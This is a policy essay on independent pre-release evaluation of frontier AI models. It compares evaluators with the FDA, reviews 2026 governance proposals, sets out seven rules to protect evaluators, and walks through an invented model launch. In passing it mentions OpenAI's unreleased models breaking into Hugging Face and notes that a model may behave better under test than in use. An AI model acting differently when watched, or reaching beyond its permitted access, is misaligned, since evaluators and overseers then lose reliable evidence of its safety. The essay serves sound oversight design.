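An auditor whom the company can neither choose nor dismiss may still find a danger a few days before a launch, and someone must then decide whether to go ahead. The FDA can refuse the product. AI evaluators cannot simply copy the FDA, because testing a model differs from reviewing a drug in ways that weaken their position.

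### Where the comparison with the FDA breaks

Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on FDA deadlines, has also studied whether the agency's methods would suit AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, each of which strengthens the other. Drug companies run trials the way the FDA wants because they cannot sell a drug without acceptable results. They also try to stay on good terms with the agency because new drugs earn more than old ones, and they will need its approval for the next one.

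No American AI evaluator has such a veto. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, specifies that its testing scheme authorises no compulsory licence or permit for new models. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA is most powerful just before a drug reaches the market and much weaker afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

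A drug also stays the same after its trial, while developers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and customers can modify it. This makes it hard to decide when a modified model counts as a new product, or how far the lessons from an accident with one version apply to the next. The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that use generative AI. According to the digital health site DHInsights, the agency wrote that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices. A drug that never reaches the market also usually goes unused, whereas OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face.

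Drug reviewers mostly know which harms to look for. They have standard measures of liver damage, for example, and trials large enough to estimate how often it happens. AI evaluators have no complete list of what could go wrong, and know even less about how likely each failure is. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to bank stress tests, because both examine only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better in a test than in use.

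AI evaluation also has fewer people to do the work. The FDA's "deep bench" let two senior officials step aside in 2020, but Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. American bank regulators, by comparison, employ more than 60,000 examiners.

Finally, the FDA can judge a drug largely from the company's data, but an AI evaluator usually has to run the product, often on the developer's own computers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the government lacks the access, methods and talent to test the most advanced models, though it could acquire them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that evaluators now get access at the company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement, one release at a time. Two of the three held senior AI posts at the NSA and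 NIST, so they know the government's side of these arrangements.

### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful AI systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined what regulators of general-purpose models could learn from the FDA. In May 2026, President Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested releasing models once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Within days he told CNBC viewers that nobody in the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", as The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026) reported.

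By July the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of the most advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Their proposals differ on who could stop a launch:

- Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluation and a government with authority to block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
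- OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would strengthen the Commerce Department's testing centre, which was then called CAISI. Khan explains that companies would have to submit their models to it, but it could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.
- Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body that would review models for up to 30 days. Companies would take part voluntarily at first and later have to pass. Nguyen and colleagues note that he modelled it on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers and gets its money from the industry.

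By then, the administration was considering a FINRA-like body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Others want something stricter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called in October for an approval system like the FDA's, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). A bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders would require companies to get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before working on advanced AI, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026).

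Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against requiring approval to release AI models. The FDA first approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after Europe, and waited another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The newsletter cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to such drugs. Like other critics of the FDA, it argues that officials get blamed for harmful drugs but not for deadly delays. It also says that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, that large companies cope with paperwork better than start-ups, and that requiring permission to release a model could violate the constitutional protection of speech.

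The argument about blame is good, and it applies to any evaluator with a veto. The newsletter is less fair when it compares the life of a model with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug, because most of that time goes on research and trials. The FDA's own review usually takes about a year. A court would have to settle the speech argument, which has much less force against voluntary testing.

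Supporters of approval can answer the complaint that AI tests are immature by arguing that a veto could push AI companies to develop better ones. AI Now, drawing on work by the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, argues that much of what we know about drugs comes from evidence the FDA made drug companies produce. But AI Now does not endorse an FDA for AI. It thinks the agency's methods would work best for particular uses, such as reading medical scans, because nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.

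Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval may not exist yet, but that lighter rules could help create them. Drug regulation developed that way. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from sale but not block new ones. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required proof of safety before sale. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required proof of effectiveness. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this is a dangerous way to learn if the first disaster is hard to recover from.

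*Certified Safe* (2024) also recommends that governments seriously consider approval, but that they put several prerequisites in place before applying it to the most advanced models. That order seems right, because officials with a general veto today would be refusing models based on tests that cannot reliably tell a safe one from a dangerous one. A veto limited to a few measurable abilities, such as hacking, would be easier to defend. Either way, the evaluator needs protection before it gets a veto, because a veto is worth little if a minister or chief executive controls the person who holds it.

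### Seven rules

The following rules could protect a company's own evaluators, outside auditors or a government testing centre. None of the rules requires giving evaluators a veto over the release, although several work better with one.

1. Different people advise and judge. Nobody who helped a developer prepare a model may decide on it or supervise those who do. Peter Marks's recusal in May 2020 left the vaccine reviewers working for him.
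2. The evaluator publishes its thresholds before it has any results, as the FDA did with its 50 per cent figure for vaccines.
3. The evaluator reports to someone outside the accelerating programme, who also controls appointments, pay and dismissal. In 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, oversaw both the FDA and Operation Warp Speed.
4. Neither the launch date nor the result affects the evaluator's time or money. OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week, and auditors in Gujarat filed false reports when the factories chose and paid them.
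5. The evaluator has guaranteed access to the model and a right to publish. When METR investigated OpenAI, it had neither.
6. Anyone who overrides the evaluator signs a public statement of reasons before the release. In 2020 the White House pressed the FDA's commissioner by telephone, and the public learned the details much later.
7. Someone outside the programme can withdraw the model after release, as the FDA revoked its authorization of hydroxychloroquine once better trials arrived.

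Thresholds can be published without the test questions. Publishing them would answer a complaint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, whose *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* accuses the Trump administration of regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". The bill backed by Sanders has a similar weakness, because the secretary who granted the permits could also redefine "advanced" AI. Under the second rule, a new threshold would apply only to later models, unless the evaluator discovered a new danger and publicly explained why the change could not wait.

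Funding is harder to arrange. AI Now objects that the FDA has to submit its budgets to the drug companies that pay it fees, which gives those companies leverage. Nguyen and colleagues would spend industry money on shared testing equipment and keep it away from the people who write the standards. They would also tie several years of funding to access in a single agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

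The right to publish needs limits where details could help criminals, but the developer should not decide what to cut. Khan suggests that companies file a complete version with a regulator and that somebody else settle disputes over redactions. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: a public rating, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government.

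The rules also have to cover models that change. Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. The evaluator could run a quick automatic check on every update, and repeat the full tests if the scores moved sharply or the developer gave the model new tools.

AI models are in one respect easier to withdraw than drugs. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone in minutes, whereas pills already sold stay in people's homes. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the evaluator should require stronger evidence before they are released.

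### An invented launch

In this illustrative example, a company called Northmere plans to release a model called Tern on the last Friday of a ten-week push. The evaluator has access to early versions from week one and at least four weeks to test the final version.

The evaluator worries that criminals could use Tern to break into computer networks, so testers will try to make Tern, with its safeguards switched on, complete a secret set of practice break-ins. Before week one, the evaluator publishes the threshold for this test. Northmere passes if the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for Tern's success rate is below 20 per cent. The evaluator uses the upper end because it wants to be sure that the risk is small enough, whereas the FDA used the lower end for vaccines because it wanted to be sure that the benefit was large enough.

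| Break-ins completed | Success rate | Upper end of interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 5% | about 25% | Not enough evidence to pass |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | about 22% | Not enough evidence to pass |
| 9 of 100 | 9% | about 16% | Pass |
| 31 of 100 | 31% | about 41% | Fail |

A small test therefore does not pass, even with a good result. The calculation is valid only if the practice break-ins are a fair sample of the attacks that matter, and that assumption is the weakest part of any such test.

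| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Advisers test early versions and tell Northmere which safeguards are weak. A separate verdict team prepares its tests. |
| 7 | Northmere delivers the final version on Monday, and the four weeks begin. |
| 8 | Tern completes 31 of 100 break-ins and crosses the threshold. |
| 9 | Another team repeats the test and confirms the result. Northmere strengthens the safeguards. |
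| 10 | Northmere delivers the new version on Monday and asks to launch on Friday. |
| 13 | The four weeks for the new version end on Friday. |

In week ten Northmere has a reasonable case for release. It has fixed the fault the evaluator found, and in its own quick check the new version succeeded in only one of 20 attempted break-ins. Customers are waiting, and a competitor plans to launch the following week. But with only 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 25 per cent, and nobody outside the company has tested the version that customers would get.

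The table shows how the rules apply that week in two cases. The first is Northmere's own push. The second is a government programme in which a minister has promised to have Tern working in every benefits office by Friday, and the evaluator is a government testing centre.

| Rule | Northmere's push | The minister's programme | What legal power adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people advise and judge | Advisers who helped with the new safeguards cannot approve them | Officials who chose Tern cannot approve it | A verdict from the wrong person is invalid |
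| Thresholds before results | Northmere cannot call 31 per cent acceptable without contradicting a published number | Nor can the minister | Failing the test bars release |
| Outside reporting line | Independent directors get the result when the chief executive does | A parliamentary committee gets it when the minister does | The evaluator's head can be dismissed only for causes listed in law |
| Fixed time and money | The four weeks start again, and nobody's bonus depends on Friday | The ministry cannot cut the centre's budget | Releasing early is an offence |
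| Access and publication | The evaluator tests the new version and publishes the week-eight result | The same, without classified details | Northmere faces a fine if it refuses access |
| Public override | The chief executive must sign a statement to launch | The minister must sign one | Only an official named in the law can override, so Northmere cannot |
| Withdrawal | The directors can switch Tern off after launch | The committee can have Tern removed from the offices | A regulator can order it off the whole market |

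If the rules have no legal force and rest only on a contract and the company's public promises, Northmere's chief executive can still launch on Friday. But she has to sign a statement that Tern failed its last complete test and explain why she is releasing it anyway. Her directors, insurers and largest customers can read it. She may prefer a three-week delay, particularly if the directors could make her withdraw Tern a few days after launch. But she may sign if she expects Tern to win the market for good. Northmere could also refuse to renew the contract for its next model, which is the main weakness of any voluntary scheme.

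If the evaluator has legal power, the chief executive cannot launch the new version until the evaluator passes it or the official named in the law overrides the evaluator. Northmere would then lobby that official instead of trying to persuade its own directors. The statement of reasons is still useful because it makes a favour to the company visible.

Even without a new law, the minister can have the government's purchase contract make delivery depend on a pass, just as Pfizer's vaccine contract depended on FDA authorization or licensing. A minister who wanted Tern in the offices on Friday would then have to change the contract as well as overrule the centre. The contract would protect only the government's own offices, because Northmere could still sell Tern to everyone else.

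A minister who dislikes a government testing centre's finding can ignore it if the centre has no legal power to stop a release. Once the centre has a veto, the minister needs its approval and has a reason to call its director, as Trump's chief of staff called Stephen Hahn at the FDA. A government that gives its testing centre a veto therefore has to strengthen the director's position at the same time, or ministers will have more reason to choose a compliant director.

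### Objections to the plan

In the example, the rules delay Tern by three weeks. If models last 10 to 15 months, that is 5 to 7 per cent of Tern's life. A model that passed first time would lose only four weeks of last-minute improvements. If one release in four lost three weeks, the average delay would be under a week. The delay could still be serious for some users. If Tern helped hospitals find flaws in their software, three more weeks without it might let an attacker in.

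Evaluators who fear blame may also keep asking for more tests. At the end of the four weeks, the evaluator should have to pass the model, fail it, or publish what it still needs and how long that will take. OpenAI's plan would let the company release its model once the deadline passed. Khan observes that the test would then have force only if the government's testing centre had enough staff to keep up. Worse, an official who wanted models released faster could achieve that by understaffing the centre. A public request for more time is safer, provided the evaluator gets only one extension unless an outside panel grants more.

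A burden on start-ups is harder to avoid. Khan compares the tests to a tollbooth that a small company reaches just as it starts to compete with the largest ones, and notes that the burden depends largely on who pays. Fees based on revenue would help, as would thresholds high enough to exempt most models.

Another worry is that evaluators who keep their distance will know less than the developers. Boeing's engineers understood its aircraft better than the FAA did, and AI companies have a similar advantage. The plan deals with this by letting the advisers work closely with Northmere from week one, and giving the verdict team all their test records but not their opinion on whether Tern should pass. That takes more people than a single team would. Khan counts roughly five leading developers in the United States. If each released six models a year that needed full tests, the work would come to:

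5 developers × 6 models × 4 weeks = 120 team-weeks

A team that works 44 weeks a year can cover 11 models, so three teams could just manage the workload and a fourth could repeat tests. Four teams of ten, plus four advisers for each developer, make 60 people. Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff, but its American counterpart has less than a third of the British institute's staff and could not carry out the plan. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships and stable careers for evaluators, with conflict-of-interest rules to keep the job from becoming a step towards working for a developer.

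Rivals may refuse to wait. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the White House postponed signing the June order over fears for American competitiveness and then shortened the review period. A three-week delay matters less against China than those fears suggest, because the British institute found that leading Chinese models with published weights were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. It matters more between American companies, which are often only a few months apart. Requiring all of them to wait would remove most of that disadvantage. If the rule covered every model sold in the United States, as Hassabis eventually wants, foreign companies would have to wait too.

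Strict rules in one large market can also spread. Carpenter and Ezell describe how Europe's drug standards, long weaker than those of the United States, moved towards the American standards rather than dragging them down. The comparison with drugs may be too favourable, since a foreign pill mostly affects the people who take it, while a foreign model can attack computers anywhere. The companies themselves want some coordination. Hassabis's standards body could organise a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), and OpenAI wants governments to agree on safety levels at which development should slow or stop. If a rival's model were already helping criminals, the government could let hospitals and power companies use Tern for defence before the tests ended. The June order already provides for early access by trusted partners.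 Under the plan, the official who allowed early access would have to sign an override and say who was getting the model.

Some people also gain from finding danger. A testing centre may get a bigger budget after a frightening report, and a safety charity may attract donors. Companies can benefit too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic was using strict rules to protect its lead and frightening scenarios as marketing. Most of this report's cases involve pressure to approve, so rules based on them could easily guard only against leniency.

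Thresholds help here as well, because an evaluator who has promised to pass a model below 20 per cent cannot fail it at 16 without explaining why. A second team can repeat an alarming test as easily as a reassuring one. Evaluators should not sell repairs for the faults they report, and their budget for the year should stay the same whatever they find. Their employer could also test them on ten models, five of which have planted flaws. A team that warned about all ten would catch every flaw, but half its warnings would be false, and it should lose work for false warnings just as it would for missed flaws.
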